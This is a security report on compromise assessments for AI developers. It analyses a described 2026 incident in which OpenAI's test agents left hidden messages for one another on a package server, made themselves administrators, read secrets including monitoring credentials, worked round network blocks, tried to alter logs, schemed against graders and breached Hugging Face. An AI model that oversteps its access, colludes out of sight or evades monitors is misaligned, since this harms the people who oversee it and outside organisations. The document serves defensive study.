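# Compromise assessment and independent review: finding out whether an AI development environment has been breached

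## What a compromise assessment is and what an AI developer has to search

A compromise assessment is a time-limited search for evidence that an intruder is, or has been, inside an organisation's computer systems. The assessors assume, without waiting for an alarm, that somebody may already have got in, and they search the systems' records for traces. CrowdStrike's *What is a Compromise Assessment?*, a guide from a large security vendor, gives the question as "Has my organization been breached?" An AI developer also has to consider that the intruder may be software it built and started itself, because in 2026 models under test broke into systems that they were not meant to reach.

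### The basic terms

A compromise is unauthorised access to, or control over, a system, account or record, whether by a person or an AI agent. (An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser.) The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists nine definitions in its glossary entry *compromise*, several of them mainly about cryptographic keys. One of the broadest covers disclosure of information to unauthorised persons and also any violation of a system's security policy that may have led to disclosure, alteration or loss, intentional or not. The second part matters here because an agent that takes over an administrator account has violated the policy, even though it is not a person and its intent is hard to establish.

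An indicator of compromise is a trace that suggests an intrusion, such as an administrator account that nobody remembers creating, a file that matches known malware, or an outbound connection that nobody can explain. The definition in NIST's *Indicator of Compromise* also uses the word "suggest", and it covers attacks that are imminent or under way as well as those already over. Somebody has to investigate each indicator, because an unknown account, for example, may belong to an intruder or to a former contractor.

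Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and the intrusion's discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the global median at 14 days, up from 11. In a separate summary, Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to intruders who stay in edge devices, the equipment at the border of a network, which often keeps no standard security records. The median includes only intrusions that somebody found, and it combines criminals who want immediate impact with spies who want to stay. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect AI models from theft, states that most campaigns by the most advanced attackers run for years before anyone discovers them. An assessment that searches only the past month (its look-back period) would miss the start of such a campaign and possibly all of it.

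Coverage is the share of relevant systems, accounts and time for which the assessors had usable evidence and searched it. CyberDefenders' *What Is a Compromise Assessment?*, a training company's guide, stresses that the findings depend heavily on coverage. Assessors can answer different questions with thirty days of logs than with a year of logs, and almost none from a machine with no recording software. The guide describes four phases. Assessors collect records and sweep them for known indicators, investigate suspicious events until they can classify each as an intrusion or noise, help contain confirmed intrusions, and advise on the gaps that the search exposed. The result is a yes-or-no verdict, qualified by the data behind it, and a statement of what the assessors could not examine.

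### Where the practice came from

The methods are older than the commercial product. *The Origin of Threat Hunting* (2017), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, traces them to the US military. In the mid-2000s, Air Force teams ran what they called hunter-killer missions on their own networks, searching data and sometimes occupying the machines themselves to find advanced intruders. The National Security Agency also had a hunt mission, with the motto "Persistent but not Pervasive". Tony Sager, who led the group responsible, explained in a comment under the post that nobody can look everywhere all the time, so intelligence about attackers has to guide the search. The blog's author, who was then directing incident response at General Electric, brought the idea to civilian readers in a 2011 magazine article called "Become a Hunter".

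In 2020 it emerged that Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered US government networks through tampered updates to Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told every organisation that had used an affected version, including those that had never hunted for intruders, to determine whether its own network was compromised and how badly. Many of them had no alert to go on, because the intruders had hidden their activity among the traffic of legitimate users.

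### How it differs from its neighbours

Organisations already pay for several similar-sounding kinds of security work. Routine monitoring means continuously collecting logs and automatic alerts, with staff who respond to the alerts. Threat hunting is a search that starts from a hypothesis about how an attacker would behave. Organisations usually do it repeatedly and with their own staff.

| Practice | Question to answer | What starts it | How long it lasts | What it delivers |
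|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise assessment | Is there evidence that someone got in, now or earlier? | A schedule, often quarterly, or a reason for doubt such as a supplier's breach | A fixed period | A verdict and its limits, a timeline if the answer is yes, a list of blind spots |
| Routine monitoring | Does current activity match a rule for suspicious behaviour? | Nothing; it is always on | No end date | Alerts, and staff decisions about them |
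| Threat hunting | If an attacker worked in this particular way, are there traces of it? | A hypothesis, often drawn from intelligence about attackers | One hunt after another | Leads, and new detection rules for the monitoring staff |
| Penetration testing | How could an attacker get in? | A schedule, or a new system | A fixed period | Weaknesses that the testers found and exploited |
| Incident response | How do we remove the intruder and recover? | A confirmed compromise | Until recovery | Containment, eviction, repair, an account of the cause |
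| Compliance audit | Are the required controls in place? | A law, contract or certificate | A fixed period, usually repeated | An opinion on the controls |

Penetration testers examine what an attacker could do, while compromise assessors look for signs of what one may already have done. An audit is the easiest of these exercises to mistake for reassurance that nobody has broken in. TaoSecurity's *Control "Monitoring" is Not Threat Monitoring* (2009) objected to US government guidance that used "continuous monitoring" to mean checking whether security controls were in place, rather than watching for intruders. A company can pass every such check while an intruder is reading its email. An independent review, in which people outside the organisation examine the evidence and report their own conclusions, is separate because it can cover an assessment, an incident response or both.

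Practitioners do not agree on where threat hunting ends and assessment begins. In a blog post, the network-equipment maker Cisco distinguishes them by breadth and depth. Assessors search the whole organisation without a hypothesis, generally too broadly to investigate in depth, while hunters follow one hypothesis in detail. Cisco also asks whether a company that has never had an assessment should be hunting at all. CyberDefenders distinguishes them by duration, since hunting is continuous and an assessment ends. *Introduction to Threat Hunting* (2023), a course from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, defines hunting broadly enough to include assessments, as any proactive search for evidence that an organisation is about to be a target, is one now, or has already been compromised. The course also notes that some practitioners don't count simply checking their own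 machines against a list of indicators as hunting, while others do. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *RA-10 Threat Hunting*, lists searching for indicators as the first task of a hunting team.

A developer therefore learns little from what the contract calls the search. It needs to know which systems and months the searchers will cover, and whether they will state a conclusion about whether a breach occurred. A team that tests one hypothesis and finds nothing has ruled out at most one method of attack.

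### The development environment, part by part

A development environment is the set of systems in which an AI developer writes code, stores data and weights, and trains and tests models. RAND identifies 38 ways to steal a model from one and finds real-world precedents for the vast majority. It sorts them into nine groups, which range from unpatched software to armed break-ins. OpenAI publicly described a real environment in its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

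Staff laptops are an obvious place to begin. An intruder who breaks into one usually wants the logged-in sessions and passwords of someone who can reach more valuable systems. When RAND scores attacks, running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count as a success unless it brings the attacker closer to the model. Getting onto a device can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the machine it is plugged into. Assessors with limited time should rank laptops by what their owners can access.

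Code repositories hold the training methods and the architecture, which is the structure of a model before training begins. Both are small enough to send over any network connection or for an engineer to remember, and many researchers and engineers need to see them. A patient intruder may find it more useful to change code than to read it. This is especially true in build systems, which turn source code into the programs and disk images that other machines run. Anything an intruder inserts there reaches those machines under the developer's own name, as happened to SolarWinds users.

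A package mirror is an internal server that holds copies of public software libraries, so that research machines can install them without contacting the internet. OpenAI ran one, built on Artifactory, partly to reduce direct contact between its sandboxes and the outside world. Isolated machines must be able to reach the mirror, and the mirror must be able to fetch files from outside, so an intruder who controls it has a way out. OpenAI's agents used its mirror this way. An intruder can also replace a trusted package with another of the same name.

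On research clusters, the large groups of processors that train and run models, an attacker would most want administrator rights over the software that assigns jobs to machines. Those rights give control over every job, including those that have a model loaded in memory. An attacker who can run jobs on the cluster can use the model without copying it out.

Training data is a less attractive target for theft because others can often get the same material. As RAND points out, developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Secret changes to the data are a greater worry than theft, because a model trained on altered data may behave as the intruder wishes.

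Stored model weights, the numbers learned in training, are the main target, since whoever holds a copy can run the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of an environment, lets a thief pay only the running costs and avoid the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Assessors also have to find out how many copies exist. Training runs save intermediate versions, researchers duplicate them, and "additional (less secure) copies" is one of RAND's 38 routes. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of one family of research models by 23 July 2026. On 29 July it shut down a further, little-used version that it had since identified.

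A secrets store keeps passwords, access tokens and signing keys for other systems, and intruders target it because it gives them access to those systems. Signing keys are the worst loss, because whoever holds them can create new credentials that the system accepts as genuine. OpenAI observed that agents that could do this had no need to leave a lasting program behind. A search for malware alone would then find nothing on the machine, even though the intruder could return at will.

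Evaluation sandboxes are isolated computing environments for testing models. Developers often run dangerous-capability tests there with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full capabilities, so an outsider who gets in may find an unreleased model in its least restricted form. The model being tested may also explore beyond its task, because the test answers may be stored nearby or on the internet. At OpenAI, the rules varied by workload. Some sandboxes had no network access, and others had limited access to a browser or to packages. Assessors must therefore establish what each sandbox was permitted to reach before they can call any connection unauthorised.

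Part of the environment belongs to other companies. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that a single evaluation firm, Irregular, was behind tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real systems. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with the firm had left the test machines open to the internet, although the models' instructions said they were not. Six weeks later, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google was also affected and that Irregular had told all four developers in late July. An intruder may target a vendor to reach the developer. Assessors may then need evidence that is on the vendor's machines and subject to the vendor's retention rules. The vendor may also not share what it knows, as when Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other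 clients had the same problem.

### Three kinds of intruder

Outside attackers have to break in, which leaves traces. CyberDefenders describes a typical chain: an unusual login, then a new scheduled task on the same machine, then a connection to an unrecognised server. Each event could be innocent, and the evidence of a breach is the sequence, so assessors need login, machine and network records for the same hours. Competent attackers try to reduce this evidence by clearing logs, disabling recording software and using the administrators' own tools instead of malware.

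An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, and so does not need to break in. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. The 32 experts RAND interviewed differed widely on how feasible some of these methods are, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The evidence is a change in how someone uses their access, such as opening too many files, opening files from a project that is not their own, or working at an unusual hour or from an unusual country. Cisco's hunters examine privileged users' activity in the same way, by place, count and time. Interpreting these patterns requires managers' knowledge of who was supposed to be doing what, which is not in the logs. An insider who memorises an architecture and describes it to a competitor may leave no digital trace beyond an ordinary page view.

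The developer's own AI agent also starts inside the environment, because the developer launched it, gave it a machine and often gave it a credential. Its traces can resemble an outsider's. OpenAI's responders, for example, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Other traces have little precedent, such as the messages that agents left for one another on the package server, at one stage in directory names. Responders disabled 311 repositories that had carried these messages. Unlike human intruders, agents also leave transcripts, each of which records one run's tool calls, outputs and, where the developer keeps it, written reasoning. OpenAI found that its models' reasoning was highly explicit about attempts to deceive the automated graders. It also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, although none of the attempts that it observed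 changed the logs used by graders and monitors.

Assessors can misread what they find if they decide in advance what kind of intruder they are looking for. An attacker with a stolen password, for example, looks like an employee. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an attack from outside, and OpenAI traced the same events to its own models.

### Why research environments are hard to search

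Most detection depends on knowing what normal activity looks like. An unfamiliar program with administrator rights is worth investigating in an accounts department, but in a research cluster almost every experiment is an unfamiliar program, often written the same day and increasingly written by a model. Cybersecurity evaluations are even harder to distinguish from a breach, because the task is to produce working attack code. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RA 10*, a page on the government's threat-hunting control, lists unusual network traffic, unusual file changes and malicious code as examples of indicators of compromise. A sandbox running a hacking test may produce all three when nothing is wrong.

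The jobs are also brief. OpenAI's system ran each one in its own container, a sealed-off software environment that lasts only as long as the job. An investigator can examine an office laptop months after the event, but a container and its temporary files may be gone within an hour, leaving only what other systems recorded at the time. Those records may be incomplete. After the incident, OpenAI announced changes that included a consistent baseline of monitoring across its research environments and additional sensors on the machines.

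Shared credentials make the surviving records less useful. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package server by design. When thousands of jobs share a credential, a log entry shows that the credential was used to fetch a file, but not which job fetched it, let alone which person or model was behind the job. Assessors then have to work that out from network addresses and timings, if anyone kept them.

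RAND assumes that frontier model weights are easier to guard than smaller secrets because each model's weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy hard to miss. This argument is strongest at the outer edge of the network, where few legitimate transfers are that large. Inside the network, training jobs save their progress, researchers move models between clusters and evaluation teams load them for tests, and these transfers are as large as a theft would be. If an intruder first copies the weights to a less guarded part of the environment, assessors can distinguish that copy from routine transfers only if they know which transfers were approved.

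## What routine monitoring catches and what it misses

OpenAI routinely monitored its research environment during the months when its agents were breaking out of their tests. The monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026, and the agents breached Hugging Face between the last two dates. OpenAI later published a timeline, exact to the minute in places, that outsiders can use to work out how an intrusion continued despite the alerts.

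### From sensor to decision

Monitoring has five steps, and a real intrusion can drop out at any of them.

Routine monitoring starts with sensors, which are programs or devices that record events such as a login, a program starting or a network connection. A machine without a sensor produces no alert, whatever happens on it. An intruder may also be able to interfere with the sensors. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that these included sensor credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA now list protecting monitors as one of ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers incidents during AI training and testing.

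The sensors send their records to a central store. Records can go missing on the way, or arrive without the details that link them to a person or a job. The store usually deletes records after a set period, so an analyst who becomes suspicious in July may be unable to see April's records. Some records never reach the security team. For example, a package server's logs may go only to the engineers who keep it running, who check them for signs of overload.

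Software then compares the records with detection rules. Some rules match known traces of attack, such as a malicious file, and others flag unusual amounts or kinds of activity. OpenAI's agents built their first message board by writing files to the package server with a credential that OpenAI had given them. They exploited no vulnerability, so a rule for known attacks would have had nothing to match. In a research environment, rules that flag unusual activity fire so often that engineers are tempted to switch them off.

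When a detection rule triggers an alert, an analyst triages it by deciding whether it is an intrusion, a fault or something harmless. Analysts have many alerts and little time for each, so they normally close an alert once they have a plausible explanation. During a hacking test, they can plausibly attribute almost any alert to the test, and they are usually right.

In the last step, escalation, the analyst passes the alert to someone with the authority to stop work and tells the other teams that need to know. An intrusion can go unaddressed at this step if the person on call doesn't have that authority, or if staff who notice strange model behaviour treat it as a research curiosity rather than a security matter.

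Losses at each step of monitoring add up. Suppose a trace of a real intrusion must pass through five steps to reach someone who can act, and each step independently passes on nine out of ten traces. About 59% of traces (0.9^5) would get through. A long intrusion leaves many traces, and with five of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99%. But this assumes that the traces also fail independently. If staff explain every trace in the same way, five traces are only slightly more likely than one to reveal the intrusion.

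### OpenAI's incident by date

Many of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI starts its narrative on 8 May, but its table of events lists an unexpected file from 20 April. Clock times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
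|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first unexpected file to the package server | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving requests for one another on the server | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server; in a separate workload, used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there | Around this date, an internal team observed message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
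| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the server at 20:15 and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes | No response reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | An alert fired; responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4 July | Overloaded the server, which went down | |
| 5 July | | Responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and preserved its storage |
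| 6 July | | A rebuilt server came online with the known routes blocked |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Regained internet access at 00:06 and had a new message board by the afternoon | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Breached Hugging Face and took credentials, data and four private code repositories | No alert reported |
| 17 July | | OpenAI, having read Hugging Face's announcement of a breach, asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
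| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert fired at 12:03; responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

The agents had administrator rights for nine days, from 26 June to 5 July, before anyone discovered it. They regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led staff to stop them came 11 days later. OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face 91 days after the first unexpected file.

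The dwell time is 91 days if counted from the file of 20 April, but that file did no known harm, and the agents had a valid credential for the server. It is 55 days if counted from 26 May, when the agents first reached the internet through the server, and 24 days if counted from the administrator-level compromise.

The delays of nine and 11 days were both shorter than the 14-day median dwell time that Mandiant reports for intrusions in general. But even these delays were far too long to prevent the damage, because the agents worked quickly. The agents extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face about 76 hours after regaining internet access. Once they could run commands on one of the company's machines, they gained administrator-level access across several of its clusters in under 13 hours.

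Even the successful response of 19 July was slow by this standard. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets, took full control of a machine underneath the package server, and created a new administrator account.

### Why the alerts did not stop it

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That is fair for 8 to 18 July, a period for which OpenAI reports no alert. Yet on 9 July its network controls blocked an agent trying to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way round them. A detection rule can pick up a blocked connection from a sealed test machine.

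The earlier failures were different. On 27 June the sensors, the collection and the detection rule all worked, and the triage was partly right. Responders found that agents in an evaluation were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. They may have reasoned that hacking was to be expected in a hacking test. If so, they treated an explanation of the activity as permission for it. On 29 June the agents ran their own commands on the server for the first time, using a foothold that lasted until responders took it offline.

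The discovery on 5 July owed a good deal to luck. According to OpenAI, the volume of the agents' activity brought the server down, and responders noticed the signs of intrusion while recovering it. Agents that generated less activity might have kept their administrator rights for much longer.

Escalation had also failed by then. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Their own responders had identified the board on 27 June. Sabin pointed out that an internal team had seen it even earlier, about a month before that alert. At least two groups inside the company therefore had important information that the decision-makers lacked when the evaluations resumed.

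Nobody connected the events outside the company until 20 July either, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared the evidence each held. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI itself was a victim. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

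### What an assessor would have asked

Staff who triage an alert want to know what caused it and whether they must act now. On 27 June they had a good explanation of the cause. An assessor with the same facts would also have asked what else the agents had done and when they had started.

The most useful question that day would have been who had administrator rights on the server and who had granted them. The two accounts the agents had created were about a day old, and no employee could have vouched for them. It would also have helped to ask when agents had first used the server for anything except fetching packages. The answer was 20 April, which would have shown that the odd evaluation was part of a pattern more than two months old. Asking other teams whether they had seen anything similar would have brought up the observation from May.

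An assessor would also have asked whether the test's rules allowed the behaviour. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Under that definition, activity traced to an evaluation can still be an incident, because incidents of this kind begin in evaluations and training runs. The guidance came out in October, so OpenAI's staff could not have consulted it, but they could have compared what the agents were doing with what the test was supposed to permit.

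By 5 July OpenAI had moved on to incident response. It had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after opening a security incident, and it had removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the weakness that the agents had used. These steps dealt with the known way in, but an assessor would also have wanted to know where else the agents had been. Records of outgoing connections from 26 May could have shown that agents had already reached the internet and used other people's credentials at Hugging Face. That episode occurred in an unrelated workload, and OpenAI has no evidence that it is connected to the July breach. Finding it would still have given OpenAI a reason to watch for traffic to Hugging Face, and perhaps to warn the company, six days before the breach.

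The developer also risked letting the intruder back in, which is rarely a concern with human intruders. Some of the research models had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and rebuilding the server did not change what they had learned. On 8 July, agents using these models found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server, and other agents joined in.

Before the tests restarted, an assessor would have asked how anyone would know if the agents got out again. According to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, the day before the evaluations resumed. OpenAI does not identify who made them or say whether anybody noticed at the time. The failed attempts could have been taken as proof that the new barriers held, or as a sign that something was still testing them. NIST, NSA and CISA list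 verifying and strengthening containment as a step to complete before agents resume work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of a hacking test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI was not ready to resume most evaluations until around the start of October, whereas OpenAI's pause in early July had lasted about two days.

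Checking administrator accounts, searching for the earliest use and asking other teams are standard steps that don't depend on guessing what the agents would do next, though good questions are easier to choose in hindsight. OpenAI's investigators later dated the relevant events to the minute, so many of the records had survived. Reading old logs would not have revealed the separate weakness in the server software that agents used on 8 July, which was unknown at the time. A developer can't assess its whole environment every time an alert fires, but searching one server's accounts and history is a much smaller job, and a confirmed attempt to move through the network seems reason enough to do it.

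### OpenAI's new monitoring

OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", and it has changed several of the five steps. It already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had focused it on internal coding agents, not research workloads. It has extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitoring covers the models' actions as well as their reasoning.

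OpenAI is establishing a common baseline of machine and network monitoring that will cover account permissions, connections and the systems that administer the clusters. It is also adding decoys, which are resources that no legitimate job has reason to access. Decoys suit a research environment well because responders don't need to know what normal activity looks like to interpret an alert from one. Automated probes will regularly test whether the controls still work, and a new tool should let responders halt every run of a given test at once.

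The changes to triage and escalation matter most for a case like that of 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

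Under the rule, somebody could still decide that an alert from a hacking test is in effect a false positive. That mistake was made in June, when the alert was accurate and staff knew its cause. OpenAI's planned list of triggers for escalation should make this harder, since it includes unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries. The company also intends to decide who may pause work and who must approve restarting it.

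Responding within 30 minutes is demanding for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, live credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure of internal data from Hugging Face. The 30 minutes also start only when a monitor flags the activity, so the goal doesn't limit how long the activity can continue undetected.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the monitors that read reasoning. It says that if the current system had been running at the time, it would have caught the initial relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible, since the agents reasoned so openly and had been on the internet for three days before the breach. The claim is also modest, because a page at the start of 10 July would satisfy it, and by then the agents would have had internet access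 for two days.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after learning what the agents had done, and it says that this hindsight helped it find this type of behaviour in its retrospective reviews. The expanded system may still miss an incident that looks different, or one in which the model writes less about its intentions. OpenAI also ran the system that reviews actions in its coding product on runs from the incident, and reported that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That test does not measure how often the system flags harmless runs, which determines whether staff will still take its alerts seriously after a month. OpenAI's retrospective reviews covered millions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand and each flag paged someone, every million runs would produce a thousand false alarms, each with a 30-minute deadline.

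The claim also covers only whether staff would be paged, not how they would respond. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents moving through its network, 11 days before they regained internet access on the rebuilt server, but the run continued. Whether an earlier page in July would have prevented the breach depends on what the person who received it would have done. More convincing evidence would come from exercises in which testers stage an unfamiliar kind of escape without telling the on-call staff, and measure how long the staff take to stop it.

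### A cyber range with nobody on watch

AISI has measured how well models break into a defended network, but not yet how well a security team notices them. Its tests use simulated company networks called cyber ranges. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier range in the spring, AISI cautioned that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute planned to add endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

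In December, AISI reported on a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the network ran automated endpoint protection, which is security software on the individual machines. But it had no security operations centre, the team that watches alerts, and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents.

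The result is therefore evidence about automated defences. Endpoint protection and the network's other controls did not stop either model. Nobody was there to triage or escalate alerts, so the test can't show whether staff would have caught the models, or how noticeable the models' activity would have been if someone had been monitoring it. The range was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

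The run times suggest how long defenders might have. Zorz reports a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took 16 minutes longer than that to get from the alert to the first steps to stop the evaluation.

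## Deciding when to assess, how far back to look and what the rules require

A developer has to decide in advance which events justify an assessment, which systems and months the assessors will search, and which records to save first. It will start too late if it waits for proof of a breach, and it will run out of staff if it searches everything after every alert. The main rules for advanced AI leave these decisions to the developer, and none requires a search for past compromise. Malaysia's central bank, however, requires banks to carry one out every three years.

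### Events that should start an assessment

| Event | Where to search first | How far back, at least |
|---|---|---|
| A similar breach at another company | Systems that resemble the one the intruder used there | The earliest date on which the other company saw the method |
| A breach at a supplier, or a tampered software package | Machines that ran the product, and every credential the supplier held | The day the intruder entered the supplier, or the release of the bad version |
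| A warning from outside | The account, address or file in the warning, and the developer's own traffic to whoever sent it | Some weeks before the first event in the warning |
| An unexplained outage | Administrator accounts on the failed system, and its traffic before the failure | The last time somebody rebuilt the system from a clean copy |
| The departure of an insider with sensitive access | Everything the person's accounts could reach, and any credentials the person created | The day the person first had access |
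| A planned move to a more sensitive model | The clusters, storage and accounts that will handle the model | The last clean rebuild of those systems |

A breach at another company matters most when the two companies share a method, product or supplier. The evaluation firm Irregular ran tests for four developers, so news that one developer's model had got out of a test gave the other three a reason to check their own tests. Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach.

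Mandiant describes groups that break into online software suppliers, steal the access keys stored there and use them to take data from the suppliers' customers. A customer's logs may show only a valid key in use, so the customer may first learn of the theft from the supplier's announcement.

Even a minor malware alert can justify a search, because the group that broke in may pass its access to another. Earlier compromises accounted for 10% of the initial routes in Mandiant's 2025 investigations and for 30% in ransomware cases, where the share had doubled since the year before. The median time between the first break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. When an analyst removes ordinary malware an hour after it arrives, a second group may already be at work.

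An urgent security update is a similar case. Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit a weakness an average of seven days before its patch comes out. Installing the patch fixes the weakness but doesn't remove an intruder who has already exploited it.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024, and heard about it from someone else in the rest. An AI developer that receives an outside warning should consider both that it may have been breached and that its own agents may have breached someone else. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face breach as a threat to its own data, and linked it to its own agents three days later. Searching its outgoing traffic to Hugging Face would have been a sensible first step.

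Outages are easy to dismiss because research systems fail so often. When OpenAI's agents overloaded the package server on 4 July, the failure could have looked like an ordinary capacity problem. An engineer would usually respond by restarting the machine, which can destroy evidence. A developer can't assess every outage, but it can require a quick check of administrator accounts and recent traffic whenever a server that connects isolated machines to anything else fails without a clear cause.

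When an employee leaves, assessors need to collect evidence before the company wipes the laptop and deletes the accounts, which normally happens soon afterwards. In Mandiant's figures, North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs under false identities were discovered after a median of 122 days, long enough to complete induction and gain wider access. For someone hired this way, the look-back period should start on the first day of employment, because the person was an intruder from the beginning.

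A planned move to a more sensitive model is the only trigger for an assessment that a developer can schedule in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that most developers' policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. Reaching a threshold obliges the developer to strengthen its protections, but these may do little if an intruder is already inside. OpenAI's policy calls for security controls during the development of a model at its "High" threshold, so an assessment that waits for release would come too late. The best time to assess is before the first training run puts valuable weights on the cluster.

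### Scheduled and event-driven assessments

Event-driven assessments use the assessors' time where there is reason for doubt, but they depend on somebody noticing the event, and a careful intruder gives no reason to look. Scheduled assessments don't need a clue, but they may come at the wrong time.

The OpenAI incident shows roughly how much the timing of assessments matters. Agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May and began breaching Hugging Face on 11 July, 46 days later. A quarterly assessment on dates fixed beforehand would have had about an even chance of starting in that period. A yearly one would have had about one chance in eight, and one every three years about one in 24. The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July also fell in that period, and either could have triggered a search a week or more before the breach.

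The comparison changes with a quieter intruder. If someone breaks in at a random moment and no event gives them away, the next scheduled assessment starts after half the interval on average, which is about 45 days for a quarterly schedule and six months for a yearly one. In Mandiant's figures, victims of espionage discover half of the intrusions within 122 days, so a yearly assessment would often come after the discovery. It would be more useful against intrusions that last a year or more.

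There is little independent evidence on how often scheduled searches find something. AKATI Sekurity's *Compromise Assessment* describes a financial institution that commissioned an assessment only because its regulator required it, and the assessment found a hidden breach. The firm sells such assessments and doesn't name the client, so the story is only a plausible illustration.

Most developers will want both kinds. Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, combines them in a neighbouring rule in its technology-risk policy. According to the text reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, a bank must have an outside provider assess its network's resilience at least every three years, or sooner if the network's design changes materially. An AI developer would need a narrower definition of a material change, because its clusters change all the time. It could reasonably count a new cluster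 that will hold weights, a new login system, or a new vendor with its own credentials.

### Setting the scope

Assessors rarely have time to search everything equally well. RAND's study put model weights first because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training, and because they are easier to protect than the architecture or the training data. RAND knows of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that has already leaked irreversibly. It also notes that most people and programs that use a model don't need to read the whole weights file. The list of accounts that can read it should therefore be short, and assessors can start by checking who approved each one.

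However, RAND's scope is too narrow to copy. It covers theft and imitation of weights but not their integrity, so an assessor who adopted the same limits would not look for altered training data or changes to the weights themselves. RAND also excludes models that a developer has published, because their weights no longer need to be kept secret. An assessment can do the same when it searches for theft, but tampering with the copy that the developer distributes would still harm its users.

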